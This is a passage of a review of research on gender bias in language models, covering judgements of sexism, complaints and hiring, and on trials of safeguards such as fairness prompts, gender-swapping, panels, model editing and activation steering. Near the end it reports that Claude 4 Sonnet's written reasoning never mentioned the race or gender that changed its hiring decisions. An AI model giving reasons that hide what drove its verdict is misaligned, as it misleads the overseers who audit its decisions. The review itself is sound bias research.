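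The difference was mostly due to Gemma leaving out illnesses for women, rather than adding false ones for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the notes.

In the experiments on blame, models were protective of women, whereas Gemma made women sound less in need of help. The models and tasks differ, so these findings do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that LLMs do not exaggerate harm to women in every task. If one model summarised women's complaints as Gemma did and another judged the summaries protectively, the two biases could partly cancel out, but the summaries could also omit the most serious details.

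Rickman also found a bias in one of the three programs used to score how positive a text is. It gave significantly different scores to the original notes and their gender-swapped copies, so Rickman dropped it. The other two rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men.

The notes are real, but the test has limits. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Rickman left out notes that mentioned domestic violence because swapping the gender would not give a comparable situation, but those notes are the most relevant to judging harm between women and men. No one used the summaries to allocate care. Rickman plausibly argues that a man with a "complex medical history" may seem to need help more urgently than an identical woman, but the study didn't measure this.

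### Moderation and complaint handling

None of these studies measures how often a working moderation system wrongly passes or removes posts about women and men, or how an employer's LLM treats complaints from women and men. OpenAI's study looked at users instead of people being judged, partly because of the company's rules. Eloundou and colleagues note that OpenAI prohibits certain high-stakes automated decisions, such as those affecting someone's rights or safety.

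Auditing a platform would take a lot of reading. Suppose 1% of posts are sexist, and sexist posts about women outnumber those about men by six to one, as in Luo and colleagues' English comments. Auditors would have to read about 70,000 posts to find 100 sexist posts about men. If the system missed 30 of those 100, the true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. Checking only the posts that the system removed would take much less reading, but it would reveal only false alarms, not misses.

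The auditors would also have to record the gender of both the target and the author of each post. A system could treat insults to women and men equally and still remove more posts by women, for example if it mistook their descriptions of sexism for sexist posts. Many users don't state their gender, so some of the author labels would be guesses.

Rickman's method is more practical for complaints. An employer could take closed cases, swap the genders and run both versions through the system it uses. This would show how often the assessment changes on real complaints, without anyone having to agree on the right answer. However, some complaints, such as those about pregnancy, make no sense after a swap, and leaving them out would remove some of the clearest cases of sex discrimination.

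### Whether people follow a biased answer

A biased recommendation does less damage if staff often ignore it. Suppose an LLM recommends upholding 70% of women's complaints and 60% of identical complaints from men, while staff working alone would uphold 60% of both. If staff adopt the recommendation half the time and otherwise decide for themselves, they will uphold 65% of women's complaints and 60% of men's. More generally:

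*Gap in decisions = share adopted × model's gap + (1 − share adopted) × staff's own gap*

The formula assumes that staff are equally likely to adopt any recommendation, but research on AI advice suggests they may not be. Bolzoni and Capraro cite an experiment by Dimant (2026) in which generous advice from an AI made people more generous, but there was no evidence that selfish advice made them less so. They also cite Landes and colleagues (2026), who found that people defer less to an AI's moral advice when its justification is obviously implausible. This tendency may offer little protection here, since the models Guo and colleagues tested could write a persuasive case for either verdict on a sexist comment.

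Other findings suggest that people adopt much of what an AI tells them. According to Bolzoni and Capraro, Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) found that AI advice nearly stopped people from saying "I don't know" to hard factual questions, even when the advice was wrong. Sabour and colleagues (2026) found that an AI with a hidden aim could shift people's preferences towards worse options. Neither result shows that people would pick up a gender bias from an AI.

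By contrast, Eloundou and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians assessed written cases with help from ChatGPT. The help neither introduced nor worsened gender or racial bias in their decisions. But medical cases have a correct diagnosis, so they leave less room for a model's opinion to influence the decision than judgements about whether a remark was sexist.

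Bolzoni and Capraro list the effect of gender-biased models on human judgement as a question for future research. They propose giving people models with different biases and comparing their judgements of women and men with those of people who had no help. But models also differ in strictness and style, so a cleaner design would use a single model and show staff a complaint that doesn't reveal the complainant's gender. Half the staff would also see the answer the model gave when the complainant was described as a woman, and half the answer it gave when the complainant was described as a man, with gendered words removed from both. Any difference between the two groups' decisions would then come from the model's bias.

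## Trials of safeguards applied when a model is used

An organisation that uses an LLM can rarely retrain it, but it can control the model's input and how its answers are used. It can reword the prompt, delete names and pronouns, run a gender-swapped copy of each case, put several answers to a vote, or have a person check the answers. Researchers have tried most of these safeguards, but they looked for gender gaps in tasks other than judging sexism. When the task was judging sexism, they mostly measured agreement with human labels.

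| Safeguard | Task in the trials | What the trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be fair | Hiring | Gender gap |
| Removing gender from the text | Hiring | Gender gap |
| Comparing gender-swapped versions | Replies to statements about gender | Share of pairs with different answers |
| Averaging gender-swapped versions | No known trial | Nothing yet |
| Fuller definitions and examples | Judging sexism | Agreement with human labels |
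| Panels of models or personas | Judging sexism | Agreement with human labels |
| Human review | No known trial on sexism | Nothing yet |

No published trial appears to show whether any of these measures narrows the gender gap in verdicts about sexism.

### Instructions to be fair

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat everyone fairly. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested such a sentence in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, using seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and three sizes of Llama 2. They took 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and changed only the candidate's name. One set of names had 25 common women's names and 25 common men's names. The other had 25 names that suit any gender, each followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". They tested GPT-4 only on the second set because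 of the cost.

The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and either rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them, or decide how much to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé, and most models also rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven models, all but GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less money on average. The pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all fields. The largest gap in any one field was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers to consultants.

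Gerszberg and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. One asked the model to give a reason for its answer. The other told it to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating candidates in a fair and unbiased way. Neither change reliably reduced the bias. The table, which draws on the paper's significance tests, counts the models whose hiring decisions differed by gender more than chance would explain:

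| Prompt | Names with pronouns (7 models) | Women's and men's names (6 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 |
| Asks for a reason | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness statement | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |

More models had a significant gap when the prompt included the fairness statement than when it didn't. Mistral's 11-cent pay gap also occurred with the statement included. One of the altered prompts made Llama 2 13B up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

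The wording may partly explain these results. A model could take "diversity" as a request to favour women and "unbiased" as a request to treat everyone alike. The original prompt may also have hidden some gaps. With that prompt, Llama 2 7B showed no difference on the names with pronouns. This would happen if the model hired almost everyone, and a stricter prompt would then leave more room for a gap. Asking for a reason made the models stricter, cutting the hiring rate by 15 to 40%, but did not make them reliably fairer. Similarly, step-by-step reasoning did not remove Qwen3's gap in blame.

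The researchers' own measure of bias has a weakness. It starts from the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect:

*Bias score = average of (1 − p-value) over all pairs of genders*

With 3,000 answers per gender, even a trivial difference in pay can produce a p-value near 0, and so a bias score near 1. The score therefore measures how strong the evidence for a gap is, not how large the gap is.

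*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on hiring for Japanese companies and found that they favoured women. Explicitly telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, so the ambiguous mention of diversity cannot fully explain why such instructions fail.

Testing an anti-bias instruction in a bare prompt may also make it look more effective than it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) compared four such instructions in simple and more realistic hiring prompts. The instructions ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. One was a warning about legal consequences that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had used in 2023. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, earlier research found explicit fairness instructions insufficient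 in realistic hiring contexts.

A model that obeyed an instruction to disregard gender could become worse at judging sexism, because it could not recognise that "women can't sell houses" is about women. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a model denied a real difference between women and men after the prompt told it to be fair. A better instruction, which nobody appears to have tested, would specify where gender matters. For example, it could tell the model to consider whom a remark demeans but to believe a man's report as readily as a woman's.

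### Removing gender from the text

If telling a model to ignore gender doesn't work, the user can hide the person's gender instead. In the Japanese hiring test, removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, because the name was the main sign of gender.

Hiding gender works less well when it is part of the evidence. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 Arabic comments from YouTube, in the dialects of Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco, and had three people from the matching country label each one. Their labelling guidelines include short example comments, three of which show what happens when an editor removes the gender:

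| Example | With gender removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Women have no brains" (sexist) | "People have no brains" | The sexism disappears |
| "Her place is in the home" (sexist) | "Their place is in the home" | The sexism is no longer recognisable |
| "I do not agree with the minister's view", about a female minister (not sexist) | No change in English | Only the minister's gender is lost |

Removing gender could help with the third comment if the model tends to label any criticism of a woman sexist. But someone must first decide that gender is irrelevant to the comment, which is a large part of judging whether it is sexist.

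A user could instead hide only some people's genders. In a complaint about the real estate office, a witness's gender is probably irrelevant and could be removed. The complainant's gender is harder to handle because she is also the target of the remark, so hiding her gender as complainant also hides it as target. To avoid this, the user could split the task into two prompts. The first would show the model the full remark and ask whether it demeans someone because of gender. The second would show an account without gender and ask how well the evidence supports it. This is untested, and details in the account, such as a pregnancy, might still reveal her gender.

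### Comparing and averaging swapped versions

The gender-swap test can also serve as a safeguard, if the user runs it on each case before relying on the answer.

In *Decoding Biases*, Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 write provocative statements about one gender and then rewrite them for the other. Six models replied to both versions. Crowdworkers judged that the two replies conveyed substantially different ideas in 26% of pairs for Llama 2 7B and 5% for GPT-4.

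These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers picked provocative statements and then selected pairs on which two automatic measures of bias disagreed. The human raters also agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Verdicts of "sexist" or "not sexist" would be easier to compare than free-text replies, because a program can check whether two verdicts match.

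An organisation could give the model two versions of each case, differing only in one person's gender, and send the case to a human reviewer if the verdicts differ. When Sharma and colleagues changed one person's gender in Reddit disputes, GPT-5 mini's verdict changed in 10.7% of comparisons. At that rate, 1,000 cases would produce about 107 for review. Some verdicts would differ only because the model's answers vary from run to run, so running each version several times would help. The check would also miss any case in which the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

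Averaging resolves mismatches without a person. The user scores each version, for example by the share of runs in which the model answers "sexist", and takes the mean:

*Averaged score = (score for the original + score for the swapped version) ÷ 2*

A case about a woman and the identical case about a man produce the same two texts, so they always get the same averaged score. The method therefore guarantees a gender gap of zero, even if the verdicts are wrong.

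The following scores are invented to show the effect. The system flags a case as sexist when the score is at least 0.5.

| Invented case | Woman's version | Man's version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager bluntly criticises an employee's late report | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "You would struggle to close this sale, since you are a woman/man" | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Nothing in the first case connects the criticism to gender, so neither version should be flagged. The model alone would flag the woman's version, and averaging corrects this. But if the man's version had scored 0.47, the average would have been 0.51, and averaging would have led the system to wrongly flag both versions.

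In the second case, whether averaging helps depends on how sexism is defined. If the definition covers only sexism against women, the model judged both versions correctly, and averaging wrongly flags the remark about a man. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would be worse, because the system would then miss the remark about a woman. If the definition covers sexism against any gender, the model missed the remark about a man, and averaging corrects the error.

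Averaging is therefore appropriate only when both versions should get the same answer. A system could first ask the model to decide whether they should, as Zhang and colleagues did with questions about group differences, but in their tests the model sometimes got this step right and still gave a wrong final answer. In disputes between two people, separating their roles requires four versions, and the user must decide which to average.

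### Fuller definitions and examples

Better definitions have more direct support, because researchers have tested them on sexism itself. *MuSeD* compared a prompt that only asked whether a video was sexist with one containing the definition given to the human annotators. This definition listed stereotypes, denial of inequality, discrimination against LGBTQ+ people, and objectification. According to De Grazia and colleagues, an extended definition of this kind improved detection by both people and LLMs.

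Both papers use the same 400 videos, which allows a rough estimate of the effect for particular models. The first column comes from *MuSeD*, which used a basic question. The second comes from De Grazia and colleagues' later paper, whose prompt defined the four kinds of sexism. Each figure is the share of videos on which the model agreed with the human label.

| Model and input | Basic question | Prompt with definitions |
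|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, transcript | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transcript | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, transcript | 67.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, transcript | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transcript and images | 82.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, transcript and images | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, transcript and images | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Llama and Claude improved with the later prompt, but GPT-4o did slightly worse. Besides giving a longer definition, that prompt asked for the type of sexism and a justification in a fixed format, so the definition alone may not explain the changes. Still, the results suggest that a longer definition will not help every model.

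Bazaid and Zubiaga ran a more controlled test on a current model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave it either a definition covering sexism against anyone or the annotators' definition, which covers only women. They also tried each prompt with and without 24 labelled examples. These are the average numbers of errors on 1,347 comments:

| Prompt | Non-sexist comments flagged | Sexist comments missed |
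|---|---|---|
| Any-gender definition | 270 | 71 |
| Women-only definition | 235 | 65 |
| Any-gender definition and examples | 238 | 59 |
| Women-only definition and examples | 206 | 64 |

Changing the definition or adding examples cut false alarms by about 12 or 13%, and doing both cut them by nearly a quarter. With both changes, the model still flagged 25% more comments than a majority of annotators did. Its false alarms included religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles.

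The two definitions also led to different errors about men. Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted a set of GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms by subject and found that 22 of 115 were criticism of men with the any-gender definition, compared with one of 89 with the women-only definition. These comments count as errors because the labels cover only sexism against women, and an any-gender standard might make some of the 22 correct. The definition in the prompt therefore affects whether the model protects men as well as women, so an organisation's choice of definition is a matter of policy as well as accuracy.

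A matching definition also raises a model's score almost by design, because it tells the model which standard the labels follow.

Examples helped weaker models more. Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested four LLMs built for Arabic. Across these and GPT-5.6 Terra, adding examples to the prompt improved macro-F1 in 35 of 40 combinations of model, prompt language and test set. With English prompts, examples raised macro-F1 from 0.594 to 0.668 for ALLaM, one of the Arabic models, and from 0.774 to 0.785 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

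The human annotators also had a list of comments that should not count as sexist, including criticism of discrimination and a woman's own account of mistreatment. The definition in the prompts omitted this list. Adding it would be a sensible next trial because models often mistake objections to sexism for sexism.

Definitions may be most useful for identifying the type of sexism in a comment. *Explaining Matters* gave definitions to a model that wrote extra training examples. The definitions helped the resulting system sort sexist comments into types, but did not particularly help it decide whether a comment was sexist.

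### Panels of models or personas

A panel collects several answers to the same case and combines them. Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, used one only for hard cases. They trained a small version of Llama on labelled examples and used it to classify each post first. When its confidence fell below a set level, the post went to a larger model playing six roles: an ordinary person, a linguist, a gender studies expert, a legal expert, a psychologist and a victim of sexism. Each role gave a verdict, received the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. Another model summarised the debate, and a judge model made the final decision.

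| Task | Small model alone | With the best panel |
|---|---|---|
| EXIST, sexist or not | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| EDOS, sexist or not | 0.899 | 0.921 |
| EDOS, four categories | 0.628 | 0.742 |
| EDOS, eleven narrower kinds | 0.419 | 0.590 |

The EXIST scores are F1 for the label "sexist", and the EDOS scores are macro-F1. The panel improved the yes-or-no verdicts only slightly, but it helped a good deal in identifying the kind of sexism.

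Some of the improvements are hard to believe. The score for backhanded compliments rose from 0.23 to 0.97, but the test included only 18 of them, and human annotators had disagreed about nearly three quarters of such comments in the data Guo and colleagues examined.

The panel did worse on comments supporting the mistreatment of individual women, where the score fell from 0.41 to at most 0.19. Classifying these comments requires distinguishing victim-blaming from neutral statements about risk. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the small model had learned how the annotators made this distinction from its training examples, while the personas introduced other ways of making it. There were only 21 such comments, but the result is a reason for caution about using a panel to decide who is at fault.

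The personas seem to have contributed less than the definitions in their prompts. Alajmi and Pergola added to the instructions in stages and scored each persona's agreement with the human labels, on a scale where a perfect match is about 1. Describing the roles in more detail changed the scores by between −0.01 and +0.04, while adding formal definitions of sexism raised them by 0.10 to 0.14. With the full instructions, all six personas, including the linguist and the victim of sexism, scored between 0.57 and 0.60. This is consistent with Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that Llama agreed less with annotators when given demographic personas.

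Bazaid and Zubiaga's results also raise doubts about whether a panel is worth the extra queries. They had GPT-5.6 Terra imitate each of the three annotators, using examples of that person's own labels. With English prompts, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.785 for an ordinary verdict with examples. Asking the model once how many of the three would say "sexist" did just as well, at 0.803.

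Neither trial measured whether a panel treats women and men more equally. A vote among copies of one model could even widen a gender gap. Suppose each copy answers "sexist" with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then for three copies:

*Probability of a majority for "sexist" = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

If the probability that a single answer is "sexist" is 60% for a remark about a woman and 50% for the same remark about a man, the majority of three independent answers will be "sexist" 65% and 50% of the time. The gap grows from 10 points to 15. In clearer cases the gap shrinks, as when probabilities of 95% and 85% become 99% and 94%. Voting reduces random variation, so a small but consistent leaning has more effect on the result in close cases.

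Using different models would help more if their biases were in opposite directions. That seems unlikely when models assign blame, since all ten models that Si and colleagues tested were harsher on men.

### Human review

A person can check every judgement the model makes or only the doubtful ones. No published trial appears to have measured whether such checks reduce gender bias in judgements of sexism, or how often reviewers just accept the model's answer. Research on other kinds of AI advice, such as the trials that Bolzoni and Capraro cite, suggests that people sometimes defer to it.

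Reviewers would find many errors to correct in the comments that divided Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate was 17 percentage points higher on these comments than on unanimous ones, or about 20 points higher when the prompt included examples. The annotators disagreed on 31% of the test comments, so reviewing every disputed comment would be a lot of work.

Disputed comments are also difficult to find automatically. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained smaller models on individual annotators' labels, but these could not reliably identify them. Alajmi and Pergola had more success using a trained model's confidence to choose cases for their panel, and the same method could choose cases for people to review. It would still miss biased verdicts that the model gives with high confidence.

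A reviewer may not be able to spot a bad verdict from its explanation either. De Grazia and colleagues had three people rate explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by human annotators for relevance, informativeness and how well the video supported them. Only one of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, a slight preference for the human explanations. The test didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's verdict. But De Grazia and colleagues cite a 2023 hate speech study, by a different Wang and colleagues, which found that GPT-3 wrote good explanations and warned that biased explanations could mislead human judgement.

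Reviewers could record their own verdict before they see the model's. This would make them less likely to defer to the model, but it would not reduce a bias they share with it. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiments, people also tended to protect women more than men, so a reviewer with that tendency could reach the same biased verdict without seeing the model's. An organisation could check for this by giving matched reviewers gender-swapped versions of the same closed cases, without the model's answers.

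## Trials of safeguards that change the model itself

Rewording a prompt leaves a model's tendencies in place. A developer can try to change them by retraining the model on gender-swapped text or unbiased answers, altering the parameters that store a stereotype, or suppressing the part of its internal activity that represents gender. These methods require access to the model's parameters, which AI companies and organisations that run downloadable models have, but most people who use a commercial chatbot don't.

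Most trials report a lower score on some measure of bias. Only one appears to have measured both the gender gap and how well the model recognised sexism, and it predates today's LLMs.

### Swapping genders in the training data

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained small classifiers on 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. Classifiers trained on such data could label even "You are a good woman" as sexist, because the sexist tweets often mentioned women and too few harmless ones did.

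To correct this, Park and colleagues copied the training tweets, swapped the gendered words in the copies and kept the original labels. Words for women and men then appeared about equally often under each label, so they no longer helped predict the label. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) calls the method easy to implement but notes that the lists of words to swap can be expensive to produce for a large or varied collection.

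The researchers tested the classifiers on 576 pairs of artificial sentences, such as "You are a [adjective] woman" and the same sentence about a man. They compared the error rates for the two genders:

*Error gap = |overall rate − women's rate| + |overall rate − men's rate|*

With equal numbers of sentences about women and men, this is simply the difference between the two rates. They also measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random sexist or abusive text a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for one type of classifier:

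| Training | AUC, real tweets | AUC, test sentences | Gap in misses | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.887 | 0.633 | 30.1 points | 25.4 points |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27.4 points | 27.0 points |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Both | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Both, after training on general abuse | 0.854 | 0.854 | 8.1 points | 5.9 points |

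Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent words, and the debiased ones had gender stereotypes removed. The debiased vectors had little effect by themselves. Combined with the swapped copies, they nearly closed both gaps and only slightly reduced accuracy on real tweets. But the classifier still made many mistakes on the test sentences, with an AUC of 0.667, and was now about equally unreliable for women and men.

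The last row adds a first round of training on 60,000 tweets labelled for general abuse. Classifiers trained only on that larger collection had gaps of under 5 points without any debiasing. Better training data may therefore achieve as much as debiasing, although those classifiers detected general abuse rather than sexism.

### Swapped data in language models

Researchers have since applied gender swapping to language models. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, used it on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words instead of writing text. They gave BERT 51 sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a full-time engineer", with 60 different jobs in the last position, and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank:

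*Score = average over jobs of |average over sentences of log₂(probability of "he" ÷ probability of "she")|*

A job scores 0 if the two pronouns are equally likely and 1 if one is twice as likely as the other. The score is an absolute value, so a lean towards "he" for engineers doesn't cancel out a lean towards "she" for nurses. For the basic version of BERT, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, which means that for a typical job, the more likely pronoun went from being about 2.4 times as likely as the other to 1.06 times.

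The test closely resembles the training. Hossain and colleagues selected news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of the same 60 jobs, added a swapped copy of each, and trained BERT on them 200 times over. A low score therefore shows that BERT learned what it was trained to do, but not that it became fairer at anything else. The only practical task the researchers tried was telling positive film reviews from negative ones, where accuracy stayed at about 92%, so the training did no obvious damage.

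Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, compared training with prompting. They gave Mistral 7B 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, each in a female and a male version, and had it choose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. For each emotion, they tested whether the model chose it significantly more often for one gender.

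With the ordinary prompt, only "pleasure" differed. An instruction to disregard gender bias left that difference on the border of significance. Step-by-step reasoning removed it, but "happiness" differed instead. Showing the model a matched pair of examples increased the number of emotions that differed to five. Training the model on 100 other descriptions, each in both versions with the same emotions as the right answer, left no significant difference in any emotion.

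Herbert and colleagues conclude that reducing the bias takes training, not just prompting, but the evidence for this is thin. With 26 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 1.3 significant results, so a fall from one to none after training means very little. The five differences after the paired examples are harder to attribute to chance, so the trial is better evidence that prompting can backfire than that training works.

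A second experiment shows how much the gender balance of training data could matter. Herbert and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 200 descriptions of women and another on 200 descriptions of men, then gave both copies the same descriptions with gender removed. The copy trained on women chose "suffering" 79 times, and the copy trained on men chose it 20 times. The two training sets described photographs of different scenes, so gender may not explain the whole difference. But a model trained on complaints made almost entirely by women might read a complaint differently when the complainant's gender is unstated.

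### Training on preferred answers

Post-training often uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *GenderAlign*, checked 3,154 pairs about gender from the usual public collection and found that the answer marked as better was still biased in 293.

The researchers built a replacement dataset of 8,000 answer pairs, starting from sexist sentences in two existing collections and passages about gender from five books. For each sentence or passage, GPT-3.5 wrote a question on the topic and an unbiased answer, which became the preferred answer. A version of Llama 2 without safety training answered the same question, and its answer became the rejected one. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

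Three people checked the pairs and judged 99.7% of the preferred answers free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected answers biased. So in about half the pairs, the two answers did not differ in bias, and the model was learning to prefer the better-written one.

Human raters ranked the answers that three versions of Llama 2 7B gave to new questions of the same kind, with 3 points for the least biased answer and 1 for the most biased. The version trained on *GenderAlign* averaged 2.51 points, the version trained on the older collection averaged 1.91, and the version trained on neither averaged 1.58.

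The second test was BBQ, a set of three-option multiple-choice questions in which a stereotype suggests one of the answers. Some questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown", and others state the answer. The bias score is 0 when a model's wrong guesses follow stereotypes and contradict them equally often. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 2.2 to 0.3 on the ambiguous questions and from 3.0 to 0.4 on the others. But the trained model answered only 30.7% of the questions correctly, and random guessing would get about 33% right and also produce a bias score near 0. The larger Llama 2 13B was right slightly more often than chance, and its bias scores fell less, from 2.5 to 1.7 on the ambiguous questions and from 4.1 to 2.8 on the others.

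### Editing stored associations

A developer can alter the few parameters that seem to store a stereotype instead of retraining the model on thousands of answers. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *BiasEdit*, using StereoSet, a collection of sentences that can each be completed in three ways. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the word that fits the stereotype is "soft", the one that reverses it is "determined" and the meaningless one is "fish".

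The method first calculates which changes to the model's last few layers would bring the probabilities of the "soft" and "determined" sentences closer together. A small separate network, the editor, converts this calculation into an actual change to the parameters. The editor learns by minimising:

*Loss = difference between the stereotyped and reversed sentences + λ × change in the meaningless sentence*

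The second term, weighted by λ, discourages edits that disrupt the rest of the model's language. These are the results on the gender sentences. The stereotype score is the share of sentences for which the model prefers the stereotyped word, so 50% is ideal.

| Model | Stereotype score before | After | Prefers a meaningful word before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6% | 49.4% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
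| Gemma 2B | 69.3% | 48.6% | 94.6% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 46.2% | 93.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 49.2% | 95.8% | 82.4% |

After the edit, all four models were close to 50%, but they also chose the meaningless word more often. Llama 3 chose it in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%.

The editor also worked from batches of the test sentences. The scores therefore show that it can correct a stereotype someone has already written down, which is easier than correcting one that nobody has thought of. However, Xu and colleagues report that the edits still work when the genders are reversed or the words are replaced by similar ones.

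### Reducing the influence of stereotypes

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, tried to correct whole stereotypes instead of particular sentences. They had an LLM reduce examples from two collections to 3,953 short statements, such as the claim that women lack technical competence. The LLM paired each statement with a fair one, such as the claim that technical competence depends on individual skill.

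During training, the model answers a neutral question under three conditions: with nothing added, with a relevant stereotype added to the prompt, and with the fair statement added. The training adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to minimise:

*Loss = error on a neutral answer + a × D(stereotype, nothing added) + b × D(stereotype, fair statement)*

Here D measures how much the model's word probabilities differ between two conditions, and *a* and *b* are weights. The second term makes the stereotype matter less, and the third pulls the answer towards the fair version in case the model was already biased. In use, the adapter switches on only when the input is similar enough to one of the stored stereotypes. Leaving it on all the time lowered one Microsoft model's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.9% to 69.2%.

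Lan and colleagues compared Acmite with several earlier methods, including *GenderAlign* and *BiasEdit*, on three newer models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. CrowS-Pairs is another test that compares stereotyped sentences with altered versions, and its ideal score is also 50%. The last column gives the average score on three tests of science, mathematics and everyday reasoning.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ accuracy, ambiguous | BBQ accuracy, answer stated | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | General ability |
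|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 81.2% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| *GenderAlign* | 35.2% | 39.3% | 61.6% | 71.7% | 67.9% |
| *BiasEdit* | 76.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Acmite | 77.0% | 82.6% | 59.4% | 68.1% | 74.3% |

Acmite had the best scores in all four bias columns with little loss of ability, but its effect is modest. With it, Llama still ranked the stereotyped word higher in 68.1% of StereoSet sentences. For Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, the StereoSet score fell only from 67.5% to 67.0%.

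The older methods did much worse than their own papers suggest. *BiasEdit* had brought Llama 3 to 49.2% on StereoSet, but here it left the closely related Llama 3.1 at 68.6%. *GenderAlign* roughly halved Llama 3.1's accuracy on BBQ. It also shifted the model's bias score from 3.3 towards stereotypes to 3.8 against them, the kind of overcorrection that Fulgu and Capraro suspect in GPT-4. Lan and colleagues trained these competing versions themselves and may not have found the best settings for them. Even so, a developer can't assume that a published reduction in bias will carry over to another model.

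### Finding and removing a gender direction

A model's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, and it often represents a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce bias in hiring:

1. They gave the model many short invented scenarios and averaged its activity for those about men and those about women.
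2. They subtracted one average from the other, after scaling, to get a gender direction.
3. They found the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model read a new text, they moved its activity to the midpoint and left everything else alone.

*New activity = old activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction*

Suppose the model's activity averages 3 for women and 7 for men. The midpoint is 5, so the method changes the activity to 5 whether a résumé originally produced 6.5 or 3.2. The researchers did the same for race at the same time.

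They then tested the models on about 110 real résumés, changing the names and pronouns. In the simple version, the prompt gave little detail about the employer. The realistic versions added either a description of Meta's culture, or a description of General Motors' culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The table gives the average advantage for women in percentage points, calculated from the paper's acceptance rates. A minus sign means men had the advantage.

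| Model | Simple | Meta | Meta, edited | General Motors | General Motors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The edit reduced the average gap in every case except Gemma 2 with the Meta description, which had hardly any gap to reduce. It had little effect on the models' general knowledge, lowering their scores on a standard exam by at most 3.7 points.

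The averages hide some variation between prompts. With one of the four instructions, the edit increased Gemma 3 12B's advantage for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points, and with another it produced a 3.2-point advantage for men. These partly cancel out in the average of 0.7. The edit also changed how strict the model was, raising its overall acceptance rate with the Meta description from 53.5% to 67.0%. A similar shift in a system that assesses complaints would change many outcomes for both women and men.

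A developer would have trouble finding the bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Whether a better benchmark score means fairer verdicts

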